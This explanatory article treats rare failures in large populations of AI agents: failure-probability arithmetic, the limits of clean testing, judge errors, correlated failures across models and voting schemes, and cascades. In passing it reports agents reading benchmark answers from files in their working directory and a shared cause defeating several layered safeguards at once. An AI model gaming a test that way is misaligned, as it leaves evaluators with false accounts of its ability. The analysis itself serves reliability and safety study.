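# Rare failures in large populations of AI agents and how they are estimated, searched for and observed

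## What makes a rare failure likely at deployment volume

A rare failure of an AI system is a harmful or unintended outcome that occurs in such a small share of uses that ordinary testing will probably miss it. Such failures matter because a few systems now run at very large volume. A failure that occurs once in a billion exchanges will happen most days in a service that handles billions of exchanges a day. Analysts in finance and manufacturing have long estimated the probability of rare events, and researchers have recently begun to adapt their methods to language models. Most of these researchers' measurements concern a single model answering a single prompt. Much less is known about systems in which many AI agents work on one another's output.

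### Models, agents and systems of agents

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is drawn at random according to those probabilities. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, write this for a prompt c and a reply of T tokens as p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(x_T | c, x₁, …, x_T₋₁).

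Even a ten-token reply from GPT-2 Small, an early model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, can be any of about 10^47 sequences (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). A failure is a subset of the possible sequences, and its probability for a given prompt is the sum of the probabilities of the sequences in that subset. A rule, classifier or second model, usually called the judge, has to decide which replies belong to the subset.

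An agent is a model that acts through tools. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. A bad output can therefore delete a file or send a payment. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60.3% of turns in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, called at least one external tool in the week before 11 June 2026. The share was 21.9% for ChatGPT, OpenAI's conversational product, so chatbots and agents are no longer clearly distinct.

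In a system of interacting agents, one agent's output becomes another's input through a message, a shared file or a common database. Agents that run at the same time do not necessarily interact. More than 10% of Codex users manage three or more concurrent agents at some point each week, according to Johnston and colleagues. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026) reports that about half keep more than one task running at the same time, up from under a third in mid-April. Many of those agents presumably never read each other's output. They increase the number of runs, which matters for the arithmetic below, without increasing the number of ways agents can affect each other.

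### The chance of at least one failure

Call one exchange between an agent and a user, a tool or another agent an interaction, and let p be the chance that an interaction ends in the specified failure. The chance that it does not is 1 − p. If n interactions are independent and have the same p, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

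For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p. Hence (1 − p)^n, which equals e^(n ln(1 − p)), is very nearly e^(−np), and the chance of at least one failure is close to

1 − e^(−np).

The expected number of failures is np, the size of the deployment n multiplied by the probability of the failure p. Once this product is known, neither factor matters on its own.

Take p = 10^-9 and 2.5 billion messages a day, counting each message with its reply as one interaction. The expected number of failures is 2.5 a day, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − e^(−2.5), or about 92%. A whole week without a failure would have a probability of about one in 40 million. Other volumes at the same p give the following:

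| Interactions | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 63.2% |
| 2.5 billion | 2.5 | 91.8% |
| 10 billion | 10 | 99.995% |

In the first two rows, the expected count and the chance of at least one failure are almost equal, but the expected count is a poor approximation of the chance once it nears 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a 10^-6 probability of a harmful output, and treats the chance of at least one as approximately np = 1. That is the expected number of harmful outputs per day. The chance of at least one is 63%, so more than a third of days would have none.

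Assuming that every interaction has the same p is harmless here. If one message in a million has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure and the rest have none, the average is still 10^-9 and the expected count is still 2.5 a day. Assuming independence is more serious. Without it, the expected count stays the same, because expectations add up whether or not the events are related, but the 92% chance of at least one failure in a day no longer holds. Agents that share a model, a prompt or an input tend to fail together, so the same average number of failures can be concentrated in fewer, worse days.

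### How large the volumes are

The 2.5 billion is OpenAI's figure for mid-2025. According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, daily messages rose from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later, and by the end of July 2025 about 700 million weekly users were sending about 29,000 messages a second. At that rate, a failure that occurs on average once in a billion messages has an even chance of appearing within about six hours and forty minutes. The count covers only consumer plans, so it leaves out business customers and the API, through which other companies' software calls the models. In August 2025, Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news item relaying CNBC, put daily messages above 3 billion.

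More recent figures are for users, so the number of messages has to be estimated. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the company's developer conference on 29 September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week (Engadget, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026*, 2026). In July 2025, users sent an average of about 26 messages each per week. If that average still held, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.4 billion messages a day, and a failure that occurs once in a billion messages would have a nearly 99% chance of happening at least once on a given day. This rough estimate may be low, since OpenAI reported in June 2026 that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. It could also be too high if newer users write less than the early ones did.

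Public figures for agents are harder to convert into a number of runs. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June, over six times as many as in February. If each user started 20 runs a week, a number chosen only for illustration, there would be 100 million runs a week. A failure with a probability of 10^-9 per run would then occur about once every ten weeks, and one with a probability of 10^-6 would occur about 100 times a week.

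As the number of runs grows, the expected number of failures rises unless p, the failure probability per run, falls. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from the company's stock-market filing that the value of Anthropic's internal use of its model Claude, at list prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Value at list prices is a poor proxy for the number of runs, but if runs grew even a tenth as much, p would have had to fall by a factor of 25 in eight months to keep the expected number of failures level.

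### A rate needs a unit

A failure probability is hard to interpret without its unit, such as per interaction or per run. Suppose a failure has probability p = 10^-9 in each interaction, and an agent's typical run consists of 200 interactions. The probability per run is then about 2 × 10^-7. If 50 such agents work together, one complete run of the system from start to end state, called a population run, contains 10,000 interactions and has a failure probability of about 10^-5. All three numbers describe the same behaviour of the same software. Someone who mistook 10^-5 for the rate per message and multiplied it by 2.5 billion messages a day would predict 25,000 failures a day instead of 2.5.

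The length of a run also changes over time. Johnston and colleagues argue that the natural unit for an agentic tool is the delegated workflow rather than a single conversational exchange. They found that the share of individual Codex users who delegate at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. Longer tasks generally mean more interactions per run, so a failure rate per run measured in January can be out of date by June even if the model's behaviour in each interaction has not changed.

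The estimate also depends on which interactions are counted, because a chatbot can't delete a database in an exchange where it has no tools. In June 2026, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns called a tool. Applying that share to the 2.5 billion daily messages of 2025 gives about 550 million interactions a day in which a tool-related failure could happen. If the probability of failure is 10^-9 per tool-using turn, the expected number of failures is 0.55 a day, and the chance of at least one in a day is 42%.

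A failure rate can be converted from one unit to another only when the failure happens within a single interaction. If five purchasing agents share a budget, each may place an order that is reasonable given what it can see, yet the total may far exceed the limit. No single order is the failure, so there is no per-interaction rate to scale up, and the probability can be defined only per run of the whole population.

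### Where the rarity comes from

Two failures with the same overall probability p can be rare for different reasons, so a test that would find one may be unable to find the other. This probability is an average over three things that vary in deployment: the input, the random draw of the output, and the configuration, which includes the run's agents, prompts, tools, memories, permissions, connections and timing.

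A model may fail every time it receives a certain odd string or request, and the failure is rare only because almost nobody sends that input. Repeating ordinary prompts will never reveal it. Red teaming, the practice of searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, can find it, but Yang and colleagues note that finding such an input does not establish how often the failure occurs. Estimating that also requires knowing how often the input occurs.

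A model can fail on an input that it nearly always handles well. Angell and colleagues measured this on five small models with safety training, each tested on its own. They used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. For each request, they first collected one greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable token, and then sampled 10,000 answers. A classifier scored every answer from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

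| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when judged on one answer per request, but they differ by ten percentage points after 10,000. These results call for some caution because the formula for at least one failure also applies to the judge's errors. Even if a model were perfectly safe, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests after 10,000 answers to each. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the classifier errs less often than this. If all of that model's flagged requests were mistakes, and the mistakes were spread evenly, the error rate would be about two in 100,000. That is too low to explain the results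 for the two Llama models or Qwen2.5-7B, unless the classifier errs more often on their answers.

Input and output can't be fully separated either. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a rate measured for one wording is little help in predicting the rate for another.

An unusual combination of agents can fail even when every input and output is ordinary. Suppose one agent summarizes support tickets and sometimes drops a qualifying clause, which is harmless while people read the summaries. Another agent deletes accounts on written instruction and causes no harm if the instructions are complete. If the second agent acts on the first agent's summaries, a customer who asked for deletion "unless the refund arrives" can lose the account even if the refund arrives. Both agents would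 look acceptable if tested separately.

The number of possible combinations of agents grows much faster than the number of agents. Among N agents there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 100,000 agents form 4,999,950,000 pairs, or about 5 billion, and about 1.7 × 10^14 groups of three. If one pair in a billion were dangerous, the population would contain about five such pairs. Exposure, however, depends on which combinations actually occur. If each agent exchanges messages with only ten others, 500,000 pairs are active. Many pairs are also nearly identical. Agents built from 50 standard designs form only 1,275 kinds of pair, counting pairs of the same design, and a developer could test these one by one. But agents of the same design become less alike in use, as they accumulate different memories and receive different permissions. With just ten yes-or-no settings per agent, a pair has about a million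 joint configurations and a group of three has about a billion.

### Whether, how often and how bad

One example is enough to show that a failure can occur. A model that samples its output can produce nearly any failure, because it normally gives every token a probability above zero, unless the operator cuts off the unlikely ones before sampling. An enormous number of outputs are therefore possible that nobody will ever see. This is why Yang and colleagues hold that safe deployment depends on how often a failure might occur. That frequency depends on both p and n, and it is much harder to measure, because direct testing at p = 10^-9 needs on the order of a billion trials to see a single case.

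How much an expected 2.5 failures a day matters depends on their severity. Rude replies at that rate would be a nuisance, but deleted production databases or irreversible financial transactions, which are among the cases Yang and colleagues list for agents, would be intolerable. For small, recurring harms that can be put right, the expected count np is the more useful figure because the cost of refunds and repairs is proportional to it. For a harm that nobody can undo, the chance that it happens at all matters more, and an operator may find even a 1% chance over a product's lifetime unacceptable. At 2.5 billion interactions a day for a year, keeping the chance below 1% requires p to be below about 10^-14.

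## What testing without a failure can prove

A developer who has run a system many times without a failure knows something about p, the probability that a run fails, but usually less than the clean record suggests. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n, which is close to 1 when p is much smaller than 1/n and close to 0 when p is much larger. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p for which this probability is below 5%.

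### The rule of three

The largest p that survives this convention solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The left side is close to e^(−np) for small p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n runs are all clean, the probability p of failure per run is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Three thousand clean runs put p below one in a thousand, and a bound of 10^-9 takes 3 billion. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, so if p were exactly 3/n, one in 20 tests of n runs would still come out clean. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6. A single failure among the n runs raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

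An operator who can accept at most a 1% chance of any failure over N interactions needs the failure probability per interaction, p, to be below 0.01/N, and showing that takes 300N test runs without a failure. Testing for one year of service would therefore take 300 years' worth of traffic, whatever the volume.

Whether 3 billion runs are affordable depends on what counts as a run. Suppose one test interaction costs a tenth of a cent, an illustrative price. If each run is a single interaction, 3 billion runs cost $3 million, which a large developer could pay. Establishing the same bound per agent run costs $600 million at 200 interactions a run, and establishing it per population run costs $30 billion at 10,000 interactions a run. If the failure happens inside a single interaction, the tester can count interactions and pay the lowest price, provided the interactions are close to independent.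 The tester can't do this for the purchasing agents that jointly overspend a shared budget, because each population run counts once however many messages it contains.

### What it costs to measure the rate

A clean test gives only an upper bound. To estimate p itself, the simplest method is naive Monte Carlo: run the unmodified system n times, count the failures and divide by n. Each run contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, so the estimate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is close to

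1/√(np).

A relative error of 10% requires np = 100, or n = 100/p. The tester has to see about 100 failures, however rare they are. At p = 10^-9 that means 100 billion runs, or 40 days of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. Halving the error quadruples the number of runs. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting, which later sections explain, are meant to achieve the same error with fewer runs.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

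Butler and Finelli applied the same arithmetic to aviation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a flight system that may fail with probability 10^-9 in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure is still 114 years.

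Software engineers had hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the failure rate as testers remove bugs and then extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the aviation requirement is 2.8 × 10^-15 per input. According to the fitted curve, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet it, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. This estimate assumes that the curve holds across eleven orders of magnitude for which there are no data.

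Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress slows as testing continues. Testers find and remove the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining bugs are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In the command and control system they analysed, the total time on test was 22 times the mean time to failure achieved at the 40th failure, and 70 times that achieved at the 130th. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each produced an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long period without failures can give confidence that it hasn't. A developer who retrains a language model after a failure faces the same difficulty, because the earlier failure-free runs tested a different model.

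Self-driving cars made the problem more widely known. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they matched the 2013 safety record of American drivers.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
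|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 65 million miles |

The first row applies the rule of three to miles. The second corresponds to 96 observed failures, close to the 100 derived above, because a 95% interval of plus or minus 20% implies a standard deviation of about 10%. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

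Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a reply on a system-safety mailing list, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. He said this would require a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each in a year, and pointed out that seat belts and airbags would still prevent most crashes from killing anyone. Counting crashes reduces the driving needed, and testers of AI agents could similarly count near misses. But the method assumes that the number of deaths per crash stays the same, which a count of crashes can't confirm. A car that crashed rarely, but always at full speed, would pass the test and still kill more people.

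### Prior belief and design evidence

The calculations so far ignore everything a tester knows apart from the count. Bayesian statistics lets that knowledge in. The tester starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, the prior, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini first worked this out for an observer with no particular opinion, whose prior is flat across all rates. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the next t hours also go well is

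t₀/(t₀ + t).

The chance of running for another period as long as the test without a failure is therefore one half, so a tester who wants an even chance of a billion hours without a failure has to observe that many first. If we count interactions instead of hours, 10 million test interactions without a failure would give a 0.4% chance of no failures in a day of 2.5 billion interactions.

A flat prior is too pessimistic for most real products, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that it is unrealistic. They asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer already gives it a 45.8% chance before the test, and the 1,000 hours raise that to 50%. A strong prior can justify a strong conclusion, but nearly all of the confidence then comes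 from the prior, which needs support from something other than the test.

The usual reply to the testing problem is that engineers have other evidence, because they know how they designed the system and have experience with similar ones. Nobody relies on testing alone to believe that a bridge will stand. Littlewood and Strigini accept this principle and try to quantify it. If a development method has produced n ultra-reliable products in n attempts, and the observer had no opinion of the method beforehand, the probability that the next product is also ultra-reliable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. The formula also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and there was no accepted measure of similarity for software. A good development process and a test without failures together support a stronger claim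 than either does alone, but Littlewood and Strigini judge that the improvement is not dramatic.

Operating experience is better evidence because it comes from real use in large quantities. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But this evidence arrives only after deployment, when the public has already been exposed to the risk. British guidelines for nuclear plants at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, although the standard also acknowledges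 how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

Among design arguments for reliability, redundancy appears to offer the most. Butler and Finelli consider a system in which three separately written versions of a program vote on every output. Each version has a failure probability of 10^-6 per execution. If the versions fail independently, the system running once a second fails with a probability of about 10^-8 per hour. Without independence, that probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10^-2. Versions often do fail together, for reasons the next section discusses. Checking by experiment that they don't requires as much testing as the whole system would have needed.

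Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that good design practice is evidence that a system has no faults at all, and only indirectly evidence that its failure rate is below some small number. A claim of no faults is hopeless for a language model that samples its output, since almost every sequence has some probability, but it can be reasonable for the ordinary software around the model. For example, if an agent has no credentials for the production database, a person can inspect the permissions and conclude, without any runs, that the agent won't delete the database by that route.

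In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that accurate reliability analysis is tractable only when the model needs to include only a few interacting components and their failures affect one another in simple ways. A population of agents that exchange free text meets neither condition.

### Errors by the judge

Computing power has made some of the required amounts of testing more practical. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that engineers could by then simulate very extensive tests on cheap machines. The doubt is then about whether the test equipment is reliable, including whatever decides if an output was correct. For language models, a judge makes that decision, and its mistakes can outnumber the actual failures.

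If the failure rate p is 10^-8, a billion interactions will contain about 10 failures. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless interaction in 10,000 (a false-positive rate of 10^-4) will raise about 100,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 10,000 will be real, so using the alarm rate as the failure rate would overestimate p by a factor of about 10,000.

Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't rescue the estimate. Their number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √100,000, or 316, which is more than 30 times the number of real failures. If f is the false-positive rate and f is much larger than p, the relative error after subtraction is roughly √(nf)/(np), and bringing it down to 10% takes

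n = 100f/p².

Here that is 10^14 runs, where a perfect judge would have needed 10^10. The tester would also need to know f to within 10^-9, a hundred-thousandth of its value, and f will change whenever users bring new kinds of request. If the uncertainty in f is larger than p, more runs cannot remove the error it causes in the estimate of p.

People can lower the floor by reading the alarms. At a minute each, 100,000 alarms would take one person about ten months of full-time work, which is tedious but possible. At half an hour each, a plausible time for a long agent transcript, they would take about 25 years. Readers also make mistakes, but these matter less if they mostly differ from the judge's.

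Reading alarms doesn't reveal failures that the judge misses. If the judge catches only a share s of failures, the rule of three becomes 3/(sn), so a judge that misses half of them doubles the number of clean runs needed for the same bound. If it never recognises a certain kind of failure, clean runs provide no evidence about that kind, however many there are. To measure s, the tester needs examples of the failure, which the test was supposed to find.

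### How far current agent evaluations reach

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more thorough published evaluations of agents. It tested 15 models, each working as a single agent, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated user and changing bookings in a database. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions, or 825 runs per agent on GAIA and 130 on τ-bench.

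If an agent had no failures of some kind in these runs, the rule of three would put its rate below about 0.4% on GAIA and 2.3% on τ-bench. Showing that the rate is below 10^-9 would require repeating all the runs about 3 million times. Even the percentage bounds are too low, because five attempts at one task are far from independent. Counting each task once raises them to about 1.8% and 11%. The study also reran tasks with reworded instructions, injected faults and altered tool formats, which widens the range of conditions tested but doesn't change the bounds' order of magnitude.

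Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. This suits their aim of isolating other sources of variation, such as server load, but it also suppresses failures that occur when the model happens to pick unlikely tokens. Angell and colleagues found failures of this kind only by sampling thousands of answers to the same request.

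For now, many failures are common enough that small tests find them. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, gives the agents compliance scores between 0.67 and 0.99, where 1 means no task involved a rule violation. On τ-bench, the most frequent violations were wrong charges and refunds. A language model judged whether agents broke the rules, which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If that judge wrongly flagged one task in 100, an agent that broke no rules would also score 0.99.

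The tests also contained errors. Earlier researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26. On GAIA, Princeton researchers found that agents could get the correct answers from a file in their working directory or from copies of the benchmark online, and closed those routes before the final version. Errors on this scale matter little when two models differ by 20 percentage points, but they would far outnumber failures that occur once in a million runs.

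A bound on p applies only to the mix of tasks in the test, so more runs of the same benchmarks would not show how often agents fail on other tasks. Civil aviation can set a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours because it has a settled understanding of what counts as a failure and of how aircraft operate. Rabanser and colleagues argue that neither exists yet for agents, because an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and it can reach a correct result by unsafe steps. They leave to future work systems of several agents, where one agent's failure can spread to others.

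## How shared causes, chains and cascades change the odds

When one failure is expected, the chance of at least one is 63% only if failures are independent. When agents have something in common or act on one another's output, failures can come in batches, get past several safeguards at once, or trigger further failures.

### Failures in batches

Suppose a deployment averages one failure a day, but failures arrive a thousand at a time because a thousand agents read the same misleading web page. A batch then comes once every thousand days on average. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 0.1%, compared with 63% if the same average number of failures occurred independently.

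If the expected 2.5 failures a day came in batches of a thousand, a batch would occur about once every 400 days, and an operator would have a 40% chance of going a whole year without a failure. A clean record is weaker evidence when failures come in batches. With batches of m, the rule of three requires 3m/p clean interactions instead of 3/p, because each batch counts as only one trial. For p = 10^-9 and m = 1,000, that is 3 trillion interactions instead of 3 billion.

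Usually only some of the agents exposed to a shared cause will fail. Statisticians use a correlation to measure how strongly the agents' failures are linked. It is 0 for independent failures and 1 for failures that always coincide. For a rare failure, the correlation is almost equal to the chance that a second agent fails given that the first has. In a group of 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.01, each failure comes with about ten others on average. A test of two or three agents would be unlikely to reveal a correlation that weak.

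*World Model Science* (2026) followed agents through long tasks and found that, on a retail benchmark, errors within a single run also clustered in time more than independent errors would. A tester who counts every interaction in a long run as a separate trial will therefore overstate the evidence.

### Safeguards that share a weakness

Correlation increases risk more when a design relies on failures not coinciding. Suppose harm occurs only if an agent attempts a forbidden action, a second agent approves it and a filter lets it through. If each of these failures has a probability of 10^-3 and they are independent, the probability of all three is 10^-9. If a shared cause with a probability of 10^-6 can also defeat all three, such as a document that misleads the model they all run on, the probability of harm rises to about 10^-6, a thousand times higher.

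Making each safeguard ten times better would lower the product to 10^-12 but leave the total almost unchanged. The shared cause is easy to overlook because it accounts for only one in a thousand of each safeguard's failures. A review of 100 failures of the reviewing agent would have about a 10% chance of finding a case of it.

Voting among separately written programs, known as N-version programming, has the same problem. The idea came from hardware, where duplicate parts wear out more or less independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that design mistakes are not necessarily independent.

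In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program determined from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After every program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with a reference program's. Six programs never failed, and the average across all 27 was about 700 failures.

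At least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 126 such cases, as the paper's test statistic implies. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, though the programs' individual failure rates imply less than one such case in the whole experiment. Eight programs failed together on two cases. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a program from the University of California at Irvine also failed on all of them.

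Voting would still have helped. Based on the published counts, a vote among three randomly chosen programs would have lacked a correct majority on about 37 cases per million, a failure rate 19 times lower than the average single program's. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 640 times lower.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For example, several programmers forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. They also suggest that ordinary testing removes individual slips but leaves shared misconceptions. If the second explanation is right, shared faults cause a growing share of the remaining failures as a system gets more reliable.

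The programs in the experiment had at most about 1,000 lines, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had described it inaccurately. The question has become practical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes, language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program.

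### Different models, similar mistakes

An operator might use models from different companies to try to avoid shared failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different such models are, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

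| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture, so the mistakes that better models still make are more alike. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, since two good models may both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

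Models that make similar mistakes are also worse at judging each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. As a result, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. A model that judges agents will likewise miss the failures it shares with them.

In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues measured how often every firm rejected the same applicant. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the share was around 20%. Not all of these rejections are errors, because every firm should reject an applicant who doesn't fit the job.

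*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions. If their errors had been independent, that share would have been only 0.003%, even if every model had been wrong half the time.

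*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) provides weaker evidence. On 46 difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared some confident wrong answers, but too few for their agreement to differ significantly from chance.

Two models can be wrong at the same time without giving the same wrong answer, so the rates of the two events differ. Matching wrong answers can win a vote, but a set of safeguards can fail together even if each one fails in a different way. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two rates in one measure, which is the share of trials in which both models give the same wrong answer, out of all trials in which at least one is wrong.

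In all these studies, models answered without seeing each other's work, and the errors occurred in a noticeable share of answers. The studies don't show how correlated failures are at rates of one in a million. Knight and Leveson's programs failed less than once in a thousand cases on average, and their failures were still far from independent, so there is little reason to assume that correlation disappears as failures become rarer.

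### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, claim that voting can reduce the error rate of unreliable models to 3.4 per million actions, the manufacturing target known as Six Sigma. The system, from the agent company Lyzr, splits a task into small actions and has five agents attempt each one. It groups answers with the same meaning and picks the largest group. If no group has 60% of the votes, the system adds more agents, up to 13 in total.

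The calculation assumes that agents err independently, that each is wrong less than half the time, and that their wrong answers tend to differ. If each agent has an error rate of p, the chance that most of n agents are wrong is the sum of C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from n. For five agents with a 5% error rate, the chance is 0.116%.

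Patel and colleagues report 50,000 errors per million for a single agent, 1,100 for five agents and 3.4 for the full system, a 14,700-fold improvement. They present these as results from three business uses: financial documents, customer support and contracts. But according to the appendix, the figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", and they don't give the number of actions tested or errors counted. Showing a rate below 3.4 per million would take about 880,000 actions without an error. The reported rates therefore look like predictions and offer no independent support for the assumptions behind them.

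For 13 agents with a 5% error rate, the formula gives 1.0 error per million, not the predicted 3.4. The system also doesn't always use 13 agents. Its stated rule accepts any answer that wins the first vote 4–1 or 5–0, and under the formula, wrong answers would win by those margins about 30 times per million votes.

Correlation matters far more. Patel and colleagues report an error correlation of 0.42 between agents on the same model, 0.18 when they vary the sampling, and 0.08 between different model families. They also give a formula for correlated votes. With probability ρ all agents share the same fate, and otherwise they err independently, so the error rate is

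(1 − ρ)P + ρp,

where P is the rate under independence. Putting their own correlations into this formula gives the following:

| Correlation | Errors per million, 5 agents | Errors per million, 13 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,160 | 1 |
| 0.08 | 5,070 | 4,000 |
| 0.18 | 9,950 | 9,000 |
| 0.42 | 21,700 | 21,000 |

Even when agents come from different model families, voting reduces errors only by a factor of 12.5 compared with a single agent, and going from five agents to 13 adds little. The conclusion also holds in a beta-binomial model, where hard tasks raise every agent's error rate together. With the same average error and correlation of 0.08, 13 voting agents make about 1,900 errors per million.

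The paper puts the largest tolerable correlation at about 0.99, but that figure comes from an algebra mistake. The correct solution for 13 agents is about 0.00005, and the lowest correlation that Patel and colleagues report is more than 1,600 times as high. They acknowledge that voting can't correct mistakes that all the agents share. A twelvefold reduction in errors would still be useful, and split votes can show a person where to look, but neither justifies a claim of a few errors per million.

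### When one failure triggers others

Agents that read each other's output can also pass failures on. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure triggers directly. One initial failure triggers R others on average, these trigger R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average size of the whole cascade, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

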